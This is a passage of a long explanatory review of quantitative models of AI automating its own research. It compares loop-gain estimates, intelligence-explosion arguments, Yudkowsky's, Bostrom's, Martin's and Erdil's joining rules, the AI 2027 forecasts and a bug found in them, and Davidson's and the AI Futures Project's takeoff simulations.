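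Other corrections raise the loop gain. The 9% is an average, and the authors expect the effect to be increasing. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, the effect would have been above the 15% threshold over those points. The value of r might also be higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would raise r to 2.1 and the loop gain to about 1.2. That rate is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Combined with the historical growth in training compute, it implies a rise of about 25 ECI points a year, while threefold growth in efficiency implies about 17. The actual rise was 16 points between February 2025 and a model released in 2026.

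They also suggest estimating the third factor from company budgets. If effective AI labour is a Cobb-Douglas function of AI capabilities and the number of AI researchers, the factor equals the share of research spending used to run AI researchers, multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3 that compares better AI with more AI. Even at the higher value, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. At the lower value, the whole budget would fall just short. Nobody outside the companies knows this share. It has probably risen fast, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But the comparison between better and more AI rests on a 2023 study, and the method leaves out the gain from AI learning new tasks.

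In a September 2026 essay, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates a much wider gap, with the loop needing to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If strength means the loop gain, his estimate implies that the gain is now 0.1 to 0.2 and that feedback makes progress only 11% to 25% faster. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues give almost the same range if labour has a weight of one third and AI has made staff two to four times as productive.

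Naam also points to OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Without human help, the company's models succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, both in July and over the first seven months of 2026 as a whole. A projection from benchmark scores would have had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, succeeding at that rate on tasks of about four hours.

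This is good evidence that full automation is further away than benchmarks suggest, but weaker evidence about ε. A model that needs correcting on every fifth task can still save its users a lot of time, and better software can increase that saving without making the model autonomous. The trend could also be flat despite progress if researchers gave harder tasks to better models.

### Several loops at once

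If chips are held fixed, software progress alone has to sustain the acceleration. In Davidson and colleagues' model, research sectors instead reinforce one another, and higher output funds more research. Feedback loops that are too weak to sustain themselves individually can then do so together.

For example, suppose software research and chip research each have a gain of 0.6 on their own, and each also adds 0.5 to the other. If both technologies improve by 1%, research output in each rises by 0.6% + 0.5% = 1.1%, so the combined gain is 1.1. For a larger network, the combined gain is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects.

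Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simulation to trends in AI progress. With only 5% automation outside software, growth in the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. Research as a whole is then far from fully automated, but software has already reached the AI-driven regime. So the simulation doesn't show that software progress could sustain itself while people still do part of the software research. They also find, more generally, that tasks AI can't yet do need not prevent explosive growth if AI takes them over fast enough, which is more relevant to that question. Tadepalli makes the same point for software alone with the capability condition.

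Revenue creates another feedback loop, even if the wider economy barely changes. A more capable model brings in money that the company can spend on chips for training, experiments and AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues consider this kind of feedback already self-evident. It is slower than the software loop because someone has to make the chips, and companies still fund much of their spending with investors' money.

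### The case that automation could trigger an explosion

The most prominent statement of the case is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026). Its authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months or less.

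The argument starts from the size of the AI workforce. Once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. If efficiency kept improving at its current pace after full automation, this workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

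Chan and colleagues then go through what could stop the process:

- *Diminishing returns.* They cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed there and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months of full automation, and a year's worth of today's progress would take five weeks.
- *Compute.* The few data that exist point against a software-only explosion if experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, which is still unknown.
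- *Data.* After 2028, the internet will probably not produce new data fast enough to keep progress at today's pace. In mathematics and coding, models can generate attempts and check them quickly. In biology, feedback from the real world is slower and costs more.
- *Hard-to-automate tasks.* The main evidence that these need not be decisive is the model by Davidson and colleagues. Nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation longest.
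- *Slow processes.* Companies could avoid some long training runs by improving an existing model repeatedly, but it is unclear how far that would take them.

They conclude that a coherent path to an explosion exists. They also say productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, though newer systems are likely approaching it.

The paper argues more convincingly that an explosion is possible than that it is likely. It gives a numerical estimate favouring an explosion for only the first obstacle, and that estimate counts researchers and assumes that compute doesn't limit progress. Davidson, his co-author Anton Korinek and Daniel Eth also helped write the paper, so its agreement with their models is not independent support.

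Chan and colleagues argue that progress would slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers, so a much larger workforce could plausibly speed it up a lot. This argument is weaker than it seems, because if researchers and compute are strong complements, losing researchers slows progress far more than adding them speeds it up. In a CES function with equal weights and ρ = −2, cutting labour to a tenth reduces the pace by 86%, while ten times as much labour raises it by only 41%.

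### Do these figures measure the same thing?

The published figures look contradictory, but most of them describe different stages or different loops.

| Source | What is compared with 1 | Stage | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naam | Strength of the loop | 2026 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | r · ε | Average since February 2025 | 0.56 |
| Tadepalli | The lower of two returns | Long run, with little human work left | 1.07 |
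| Chan and colleagues | r alone | After full automation | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Davidson and colleagues | Combined gain of several loops | Software fully automated, 5% elsewhere | Above 1 |

The loop gain can be 0.56 today and exceed 1 later if ε rises. Naam disagrees with Cunningham and colleagues about the present, and the weight of labour in research could explain most of the difference.

Combining r from one source with ε from another requires the same definition of research effort for both. If effort means only researchers' work, r is about 1.3 on the OpenAI figures and ε is about 0.56, for a gain of 0.73. If effort includes compute, r is 0.96 and ε is 0.19, for a gain of 0.18. Both gains are below 1. The gain passes 1 only if r is near the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite and the fourfold productivity gain is taken at face value.

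Even if the gain in AI research is above 1, the resulting progress might not spread to other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Progress could accelerate in coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, while AI improved much more slowly at messier work.

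### Acceleration without a singularity

A loop gain above 1 means that progress speeds up. The formula produces a singularity because it also assumes that the gain stays above 1 by a fixed amount. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can be faster than exponential forever without reaching infinity in finite time.

His main example is dA/dt = A · log(A), where A is the capability of AI. The growth rate is log(A), so it rises slowly as A grows. If A starts at 10, it reaches about 500 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and 10^20 after three, but it remains finite at every date. The loop's gain stays above 1 but falls towards it. The simple model in this section also produces this kind of growth if the gain is exactly 1 and outside inputs keep growing.

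Under the usual formula, this looks like an unlikely coincidence. Ord replies that the formula is an assumption, chosen largely for convenience. His point is somewhat persuasive for the transition, when ε keeps changing and no single exponent describes growth.

His second argument is that a singularity requires the generation time (how long it takes to go once around the loop) to shrink rapidly towards zero. The idea production function assumes that better software helps research immediately. If each generation of AI instead takes at least three months to build, capabilities can't become infinite at a finite date, however large each improvement is, because that would take infinitely many generations. But if the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many generations fit into a year.

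Ord therefore considers a singularity harder to achieve than the economic models suggest, and expects any period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when companies can't shorten the generation time further. He also notes that these models describe growth in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence, so they may understate what AI could do by becoming smarter. Growth can still be fast when the generation time is fixed. If four successive three-month generations improved software by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16, it would be 1,024 times better after a year.

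## How can a simple model join the two regimes?

Four published rules join the two regimes with only a few extra parameters. They agree about the limits and differ a lot in between.

### The hard switch

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a rule with no middle at all. Sammy Martin's *Modelling Continuous Progress* (2020) quotes his equations. While people do the research, computing speed s grows exponentially with calendar time t:

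s = e^t

Yudkowsky then supposes that the chip engineers themselves run on the computers they design. Let y be the working time that the engineers experience. Chip speed now depends on y instead of the calendar, and faster chips give the engineers more working time per year:

dy/dt = e^y

He assumed that chip speed doubles with every 18 months of the engineers' work. The first doubling after the switch then takes 13 calendar months, because the engineers speed up along the way. The next two take 6.5 and 3.25 months, and the whole series adds up to 26 months.

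Bostrom's version uses the formula behind his crossover, effort divided by difficulty, and keeps outside effort in the equation as a constant, c. (Here I is the system's intelligence, not research effort or investment.) Since computing speed has nevertheless grown exponentially, he takes the difficulty to be falling as 1/I. This gives:

- before the switch: dI/dt = c · I
- after the switch: dI/dt = (c + I) · I = c · I + I²

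Without c, the second line describes the same growth as Yudkowsky's equation. Yudkowsky tracks how much working time the engineers have experienced, and Bostrom tracks how fast that time passes.

For example, suppose c = 1, the system starts at I = 1, and the switch is at I = 4, the level of AGI. Before the switch, I doubles every 0.69 units of time, so it reaches 4 at t = 1.39. In the formula, I then goes to infinity in another 0.22 units, at t = 1.61. If a doubling takes a year before the switch, AGI arrives after two years and I becomes infinite about four months later.

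The model's obvious weakness is its abrupt switch, which leaves out AI tools that help researchers only a little. At I = 3.99 the AI contributes nothing to research, and at I = 4 it contributes four times as much as all human researchers combined, so the growth rate jumps from 1 to 5.

The I² term is just as questionable. In the idea production function, it corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, so ideas never get harder to find and the returns to research, r, are infinite. The estimates of r from past software progress were mostly between 1 and 4. Bostrom allowed that returns might diminish, but thought that progress so far suggested the opposite. However, the industry kept adding engineers and money during that progress, so the exponential growth he had in mind didn't come from constant effort.

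### A weight that rises with intelligence

Martin wanted to model a view held by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects AI to speed up AI development slightly, then significantly, and only later radically. To do this, he put a weight in front of Bostrom's I² term:

dI/dt = c · I + w(I) · I²

w(I) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d · (I − I_AGI)))

The weight follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 and equals one half at the AGI level. The parameter d controls how steeply the curve rises, and with an infinite d it becomes Bostrom's switch.

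Martin's simulations with smoother transitions left the exponential trend earlier and reached AGI earlier. AGI arrived at t = 1.5 with d = 0.5 and after t = 2 with the hard switch.

A cruder version of the earlier example shows why. Suppose AI contributes nothing below I = 2, has a weight of one half between I = 2 and I = 4, and has full weight after that. Growth from I = 1 to I = 2 still takes 0.69, but growth from 2 to 4 takes only 0.29, compared with 0.69 under the hard switch. The last stretch takes 0.22 as before, so I reaches infinity at t = 1.20 instead of 1.61.

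The table adds two of Martin's logistic curves, with the same starting point and the same AGI level.

| Joining rule | AGI (I = 4) | Infinity | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard switch at I = 4 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| Half weight from I = 2 to I = 4 | 0.98 | 1.20 | 0.22 |
| Logistic, d = 2 | 1.20 | 1.44 | 0.24 |
| Logistic, d = 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.14 | 0.27 |

The smooth curves reach infinity sooner only because they reach AGI sooner. They take slightly longer after AGI, because with a logistic weight some of the feedback is still missing at I = 5 or 6. The delay is small because growth is already so fast by then.

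Where the gradual stage occurs matters more than how gradual it is. If the half-weight stage ran from I = 4 to I = 8 instead, the model would reach infinity at t = 1.69, later than with the hard switch. So Martin's result holds if a gradual transition means extra help from AI before AGI, but not if the first AGI is poor at research and takes a while to become useful.

His weight also uses a single parameter, d, to set both how gradual the transition is and how much feedback exists at the start. As d gets smaller, the curve gets flatter, and in the limit the weight is one half everywhere. So in the most gradual transition the formula allows, AI has half its full effect from the beginning. Martin wanted d = 0 to mean no feedback, so he had to set the weight to zero by hand in his code. A separate parameter for the initial amount of feedback would have avoided this.

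#### Suddenness and speed

Another parameter, s, multiplies the feedback term and sets its eventual strength. With s = 0.1, growth after AGI is much slower, even if the feedback begins fairly abruptly. This helps separate disagreements about how suddenly AI becomes able to improve itself from disagreements about how fast it improves afterwards, which people often conflate.

A commenter thought Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about whether takeoff would happen in a single project or across the world, rather than about how sudden it would be. Martin answered that where takeoff happens depends largely on how sudden it is, since a project can leave everyone behind if a lead of a few months gives it a large enough advantage. He added that a smooth curve could also be steep enough for this to happen.

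He then tried to reproduce Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. With s = 5 and AGI at I = 3, and with time scaled so that the economy doubles every 23 years without AI feedback, the smoothest curve gave doublings of 9 years, 4 years and about 1 year. The hard switch gave two doublings of 23 years and then one of about a year. (Solving the equation directly gives 14 years for the second of these, because the switch falls in the middle of it, but there is still no four-year doubling.)

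Martin called the step from his model to the real economy "irresponsible", and these parameters were only the second set he had tried. In the smooth scenario, the economy first doubles in 9 years, but at its current growth rate it would take about 23. The model therefore produces a slow takeoff by assuming that AI has more than doubled economic growth at the start.

### An exponent that rises over time

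Erdil's Metaculus essay ends with a sketch of a smooth transition between his own two laws. In his model, A is the yearly output of AI systems, I is again the yearly investment, and k and b are the rate and the exponent that he estimated from the limits. The joining rule is

dA/dt = k · (A + I)^(q(1+b)) · I^((1−q)(1+b))

(The exponent q is Erdil's ρ, renamed because ρ already stands for substitution between tasks.) When q = 0, the first factor disappears, leaving the human-limited law, k · I^(1+b), and when q = 1, the second disappears, leaving the AI-driven law. Over time q rises, and AGI corresponds to q ≈ 1.

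Runaway growth begins before that. If investment stays fixed and AI output is much larger than investment, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(q(1+b)−1), so it rises with A when q is above 1/(1+b), which is two thirds for Erdil's b of 0.5. This is the same condition on the loop gain as before, with q(1+b) as the gain.

Growth speeds up well before the threshold too. If investment grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of AI output eventually settles at 1.5n when q = 0, 2n when q is a third, 3n when q is a half and 6n when q is 0.6. Most of the acceleration below the threshold comes when q is close to it, as it did with the automated share and Amdahl's law.

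Erdil chose schedules based on views about when AGI would arrive instead of using an estimate for q, added an assumption about how investment would respond, and ran simulations. For many plausible settings, AGI was visible a year or two in advance, and growth in the year before the singularity was typically between 30% and 70%. The takeoff was slow by Christiano's definition in some runs but not in others. Erdil was surprised that an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling was more likely than a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling.

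His final forecasts were:

- AGI has a big impact on economic growth years before the singularity: 95%
- world output doubles in eight years before it doubles in two: 75%
- world output doubles in four years before it doubles in one: 50%

The last of these is close to an admission that the model can't settle the question. The simulations calculate the path of output from an assumed schedule for q, so assuming that q rises quickly will mostly produce a fast takeoff.

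The schedule also depends only on calendar time. If AI progress suddenly became twice as fast, q would still rise at the old pace, so the model leaves out the possibility that AI takes over more research tasks because it has improved. Martin's weight includes this effect, since it depends on I. If q depended on A in the same way, it would probably rise more slowly at first and more quickly near the end than a steady schedule with the same AGI date.

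### Multipliers between milestones

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, came with two forecasts that join the regimes in another way. They divide the transition into milestones, estimate how much faster AI makes research at each one, and draw a curve between the estimates.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) start from a superhuman coder (SC), which can do the coding work of a company's best engineer much faster and is cheap enough to run in many copies. For each gap between milestones, they estimate how long people would need to cross it without AI help and how much faster algorithmic progress runs at each end of the gap (the progress multiplier).

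They put the SC's multiplier at only 5. The SC would make writing code about 100 times as fast, but the rest of the research would still limit the pace. The later multipliers are 25 for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), and 2,000 for artificial superintelligence (ASI). The SIAR is vastly better than the best human researcher, and ASI is vastly better than people at every cognitive task.

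Between two milestones, the multiplier v rises exponentially with progress. If p is the progress made so far, P is the progress needed, and v0 and v1 are the multipliers at the two ends, then

v = v0 · (v1/v0)^(p/P)

calendar time = P · (1/v0 − 1/v1) / ln(v1/v0)

| Gap | Time needed without AI (median) | Multiplier | Time with AI, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
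| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

Under the formula, 118 years of human research takes about ten months. The published median of about a year comes from a simulation that also allows for wide uncertainty. The 80% range for how long the last gap would take without AI is 2.4 years to a million years.

Nearly half of the ten months falls in the first gap, where the multiplier is lowest. If the SC's multiplier were 2 instead of 5, that gap would take almost nine months. The four-year estimate is just as uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first SC is already a SAR. Otherwise, they expect 1.5 to 10 years, depending on whether the missing skills require new training environments, much more computing power or a scientific breakthrough.

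Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used the same kind of curve for the period before the SC, which covers most of the transition, and called its effect "intermediate speedups". They estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, the SC would require. The model then moves forward one day at a time. If the multiplier is 1.1, a day of research counts as 1.1 days of algorithmic progress, which raises the multiplier slightly for the next day. They attributed half of AI progress to computing power, which AI help doesn't speed up, so the overall pace is the average of the multiplier and 1.

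*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a commentary on the forecast, compares the estimates: 1.03 to 1.3 for the tools of the time, 1.05 to 1.6 for AI that has mastered RE-Bench (a set of AI research tasks from METR), and 5 for the SC. The values between 1.6 and 5 therefore come from the curve. The commentary praises the work as thorough but warns against taking its conclusions too seriously.

### What the curve implied about the past

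In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. In one test, he ran the intermediate speedups backwards. The formula has no special starting date, so he let p go below zero and calculated the pace of progress in earlier years.

For 2022, the overall pace came out at about 0.6 times what it would have been without AI help, which would mean that AI tools were slowing research down. For earlier years, this multiplier falls towards zero, as if people without AI could make no algorithmic progress. By titotal's calculation, progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. But in Lifland and Jurkovic's own document, Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022–2024 had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

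Setting the multiplier to 1.1 in 2025 didn't prevent this, because the formula also needs a value of about 1 in 2022. titotal calculated that an exponential curve through both points would reach only 1.17 at the SC, so AI would have hardly any effect on research even after it had automated all the coding.

Lifland and his co-authors replied at length in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* in December 2025. They traced the problem to a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the *extra* speed from AI, which is the multiplier minus 1, and then add the 1 back:

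v = 1 + (v0 − 1) · ((v1 − 1)/(v0 − 1))^(p/P)

The table compares the two formulas when the multiplier is 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the SC, which was Lifland's median for this model.

| Share of the way to the SC | Published code | Intended formula |
|---|---|---|
| −50% (the past) | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 75% | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 |

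The two curves start and end at the same values, but halfway along, research is 3.06 times as fast under the published code and 1.87 times as fast under the intended formula. If the SC requires 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace, it arrives after 31 months with the published code and 39 months with the intended formula. In the full simulation, fixing the bug delayed the median SC arrival date by nine months.

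In the intended formula, the missing 1 is the constant contribution of human researchers, and AI adds a term that grows exponentially with progress. This is the same as Martin's equation with a fixed weight. The published code had only the exponential term, as in Yudkowsky's equation. It therefore treated human research as part of AI's contribution, so human research shrank along with AI when titotal ran the model backwards. The mistake makes little difference between later milestones, where humans contribute a small share of the total. Halfway between the milestones at 5 and 25, for example, the published code gives 11.2 and the intended formula gives 10.8.

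The reply also mentions a smaller error. The starting value of 1.1 compared research with AI to research without it, but the model applied it to the pace of 2024, which already included some help from AI.

Titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted corrections to this model. Together with a few corrections the forecasters made on their own, these moved Lifland's median for the SC from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of an SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project has since replaced the interpolation with its AI Futures Model, which models research automation in more detail.

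Lifland and his co-authors rejected most of titotal's other criticisms and argued that backcasts should not be decisive, because the past data are few and noisy. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* agrees that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with the past. That defence is fair when a curve misses a few data points, but it doesn't cover a multiplier below 1, which contradicts what the forecasters themselves believed about the past and changed the forecast by most of a year.

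The forecasters checked the corrected curve against the average of six people's estimates of past multipliers, which was 1.09 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The curve fits these estimates reasonably well. But all six people worked on the forecast or were connected with the AI Futures Project, so the check mainly shows that the model now matches the views of its makers and their associates. After the correction, the version of the model in which each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last matched METR's past time horizons better, which the forecasters attribute largely to luck. The version in which every doubling is equally hard matched them less well.

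### The same test for the other curves

Anyone who proposes a joining curve can test it in an afternoon by running it backwards, and the other three curves could have been tested the same way. Jurkovic's range of 3% to 30% is a guess, but it can serve as a rough standard. METR's 2025 trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down, is a reason to take the lower end seriously.

The hard switch implies a multiplier of exactly 1 until AGI. Even a 3% gain before then contradicts this, but the error is small while the gain is small.

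Suppose I = 1 in the worked example of Martin's model represents the period of those early tools. With d = 0.5, AI was already speeding up progress by 18% in that period, which is within the range. With d = 2, the speedup was only 0.2%. The speedup falls within the range only if d is between about 0.3 and 1.2. These limits on d rule out both a sudden switch and a nearly flat curve in that example, but they don't give a date for AGI, because the AGI level of 4 was arbitrary.

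Erdil's exponent can be estimated in a similar way. Dividing his joining rule by the human-limited law gives the progress multiplier:

progress multiplier = (1 + A/I)^(q(1+b))

In his figures for 2021, AI output was half of investment, and the ratio was about the same in the 2025 figures from Gartner and Stanford. With b = 0.5, a gain of 3% corresponds to q = 0.05 and a gain of 30% to q = 0.43, both below the threshold of two thirds. Erdil had written that a way to measure this exponent over time would be very useful, and repeated estimates of the multiplier would provide one. But these estimates would have all the problems of using market statistics for A and I. The formula also caps the multiplier at about 1.8 while AI output is half of investment, however good AI becomes at research.

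A backcast is much better at rejecting curves than at choosing between those that pass. If the SC made algorithmic progress 3 times as fast instead of 8.5 times, the multiplier halfway back in the corrected *AI 2027* formula would have been 1.02 instead of 1.01, a difference nobody could have measured. But the SC would arrive after 47 months instead of 39.

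## How do detailed simulations automate research task by task?

Detailed simulations calculate the strength of the feedback from the tasks AI can do, whereas the curves above set it directly as a weight, an exponent or a multiplier. The modeller decides which tasks AI can do at each level of capability, and the program calculates how much this speeds up research, how much AI improves as a result, and which further tasks it can then do. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model does this for the whole world economy, the AI Futures Model does it for one leading AI company, and a model by METR's Thomas Kwa does it with two equations.

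### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Davidson built the model for his 2023 report on takeoff speeds, which Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published. He measures AI capability by effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A training run with 2025 software may be worth ten equally large runs with 2020 software. In each time step the program goes through the same loop:

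1. Multiply software efficiency, computing power per dollar and dollars spent on the largest training run. The result is the effective compute of that run.
2. Look up the share of cognitive tasks that an AI of this size can do, and check that there are enough chips to run it in place of the people who do them now.
3. Put people, machines and AI into three CES functions, one each for ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research.
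4. Convert the research output into better chips and better software, and the economic output into new machines and a larger training budget.
5. Start again with the new values.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* summarises the model mathematically. Only labour and general productivity follow fixed paths, and the other variables depend on earlier steps. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where readers can change the inputs and rerun the simulation.

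For step 3, Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5. With that value, output at least doubles if AI does half of the tasks, and rises eightfold if AI labour on those tasks is unlimited. Some tasks always need machines or, in software research, computing power for experiments. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers with no extra machines would multiply world output by only about 6 and the pace of hardware research by about 100.

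Step 4 uses the idea production function. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative research spending produces five doublings of computing power per dollar and 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Because the cumulative total includes past spending, new spending takes a long time to have much effect. If growth in yearly spending on hardware research suddenly rose from 5% to 17%, the cumulative total would take about eight years to reach even 10% growth.

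Davidson also assumes that investors "wake up" once AI can readily automate about 6% of the economy's tasks. From then on, the share of the world's AI chips in the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap, and research budgets grow faster. These assumptions are a guess about how investors would react, based partly on how fast armies and industries have expanded in the past, rather than a result of the task model.

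### The distance from 20% to 100%

The lookup in step 2 contains most of what the model assumes about the transition. In the best-guess scenario, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks after a training run of 10^32 operations with 2020 software, and all of them after 10^36. The gap is four orders of magnitude (OOM), so full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20% level. Davidson considers anything from one to eight OOM possible, and his evidence points in different directions:

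| Evidence | Reasoning | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems of the time | Scaling them up 300-fold would probably not have been enough for 20% of tasks | below 9 OOM |
| Language models | GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and crossing the gap might take two such steps | about 5 OOM |
| Brain size | A brain ten times as large might add 120 IQ points, and an AI model ten times as large might need 100 times the training | about 2 OOM |
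| Length of tasks | Training on tasks of a few seconds might be enough for 20%, while the rest might need training on tasks of a month | above 5 OOM |

The brain comparison is the weakest of these. It extrapolates far beyond any human brain, and Davidson points out that it doesn't account for how uneven AI abilities are. An AI that is superb at a few tasks could automate 20% of tasks long before it was generally capable, which would widen the gap. But companies may find it so awkward to hand over part of a job that by the time an AI can do 20% of tasks in practice, it is already close to doing all of them, which would narrow the gap. The estimate of four OOM is a compromise between these considerations and isn't based on measurement.

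How long it takes to cross the gap depends on how fast effective compute grows. With human investment alone, Davidson expects growth of about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year at first, and 0.4 once companies can no longer raise the share of chips used in the largest training run. At an average of 0.5, crossing four OOM takes eight years. Bottlenecks added in the full simulation lengthen this to 12 years, and AI's help with research and economic growth then shortens it to five.

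Automation speeds up the crossing about 2.4 times. Amdahl's law gives nearly the same factor, 2.5, without a simulation. If a share f of tasks is automated, progress runs 1/(1 − f) times as fast as without AI, so if f rises evenly from 20% to 100% across the gap, the crossing takes 40% as long. Davidson also notes that his results closely match a toy model. The agreement is partly luck, because his CES functions allow larger speed-ups than Amdahl's law, while slow investment and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas reduce them.

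Partial automation also brings the date of full automation forward. Davidson took his estimates of the compute needed for AGI from Cotra's earlier forecast, *Bio Anchors*, which had a median date of 2053. His own median was 2043, and he estimates that help from AI before AGI brings the date forward by about six years. Compute and algorithms have since progressed faster than he assumed, so updated data give earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s for Davidson's model with these updates.

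The model leaves out training data and most of the delay between developing an AI system and using it. It also assumes that people move to the remaining tasks as soon as AI takes over their old ones. Davidson conceded in a discussion of the report that this assumption is wrong for an AI that replaces a whole occupation, such as truck driving, and that delays would slow takeoff. He expected delays to matter less in AI research, where AI usually takes over part of a job.

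### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced the *AI 2027* forecasts with a single model in December 2025. It concentrates on software research at one company and distinguishes two skills. Coding includes all the work of implementing experiments. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The growth of the company's staff and chips follows a projection that the modellers enter in advance. For each moment, the program then calculates:

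1. *Capability.* Computing power for training times software efficiency gives effective compute, E.
2. *Automated share.* The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows a logistic curve in log E.
3. *Efficiency.* AI does a newly automated task somewhat faster than human coders at first, and speeds up further as a power of E.
4. *Coding labour.* The program divides human coders and the chips that run AI coders among the tasks in the most productive way, and combines the tasks in a CES function with ρ = −2.
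5. *Experiments.* It raises coding labour to a power of about 0.5, because coders who work in parallel get in each other's way, and combines the result with computing power for experiments.
6. *Research effort.* The number of experiments times average research taste gives research effort.
7. *Software.* The idea production function turns research effort into software efficiency, which changes E.

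The logistic curve in step 2 levels off at 105%, a figure METR (2026) calls "somewhat arbitrary". A logistic curve never reaches its upper limit, so a limit of 100% would always leave some coding for people. With a limit of 105%, the curve passes 100% at a finite level of E. In the model, that level corresponds to the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace the company's entire coding staff.

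Very good AI coders have a limited effect in this model because of steps 4 and 5. Coding labour and experiment compute are slight complements (ρ of about −0.15), so there is a ceiling on how much even unlimited coding labour could speed up research. The modellers' 90% range for that ceiling is a factor of 2 to 201. The table shows the formula's results for ceilings of 2, 20 and 201, with compute and research taste unchanged.

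| Coding labour multiplier | Pace of research, ceiling of 2 | Ceiling of 20 | Ceiling of 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.03 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 32 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 5.5 |

The value of 1.8 is the modellers' median estimate for the AI of late 2025, and 32 is the full model's median when the AC arrives, according to an August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project. So even after AI takes over all the coding, research may go only about twice as fast unless AI also becomes good at choosing experiments.

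#### Research taste

The model measures AI's taste on a human scale. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7 and so gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. AI moves up this scale at a steady rate as log E grows, and replaces the researchers it has overtaken. The company's average taste rises slowly while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and faster once everyone relies on AI's judgement.

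Kwa questioned two parts of this scheme. A plain average may understate the influence of a few outstanding people, who can matter far more than their share of the headcount because they set the direction for everyone else. One of the modellers agreed that the average was not ideal and said the team had run out of time to change it. Kwa also did not know whether someone nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas 50 times as good, as the formula implies. The modellers do put limits on taste far above the human range. Within the human range, they cited a survey of only 12 people in which the steps were about equally valuable.

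After the AC, whether progress accelerates on its own depends on taste. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. With chips and coding held constant, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(m−β), so progress accelerates when the loop gain, m/β, is greater than 1. In the median case, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to a loop gain of about 0.8. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. The *AI 2027* forecast had assumed that each doubling would take about 0.7 times as long as the last, which corresponds to a loop gain of about 2.

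### Why full coding automation moved 3 to 5 years later

With median parameters, the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if each doubling of METR's time horizon was easier than the last, and in September 2028 if all doublings were equally hard. The new model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the longer delay of five years as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
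| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | about 1 year |
| Smaller effect of AI help before the superhuman coder | about 2 years |
| Slower growth of chips and staff | about 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments as a separate input | about 1 year |

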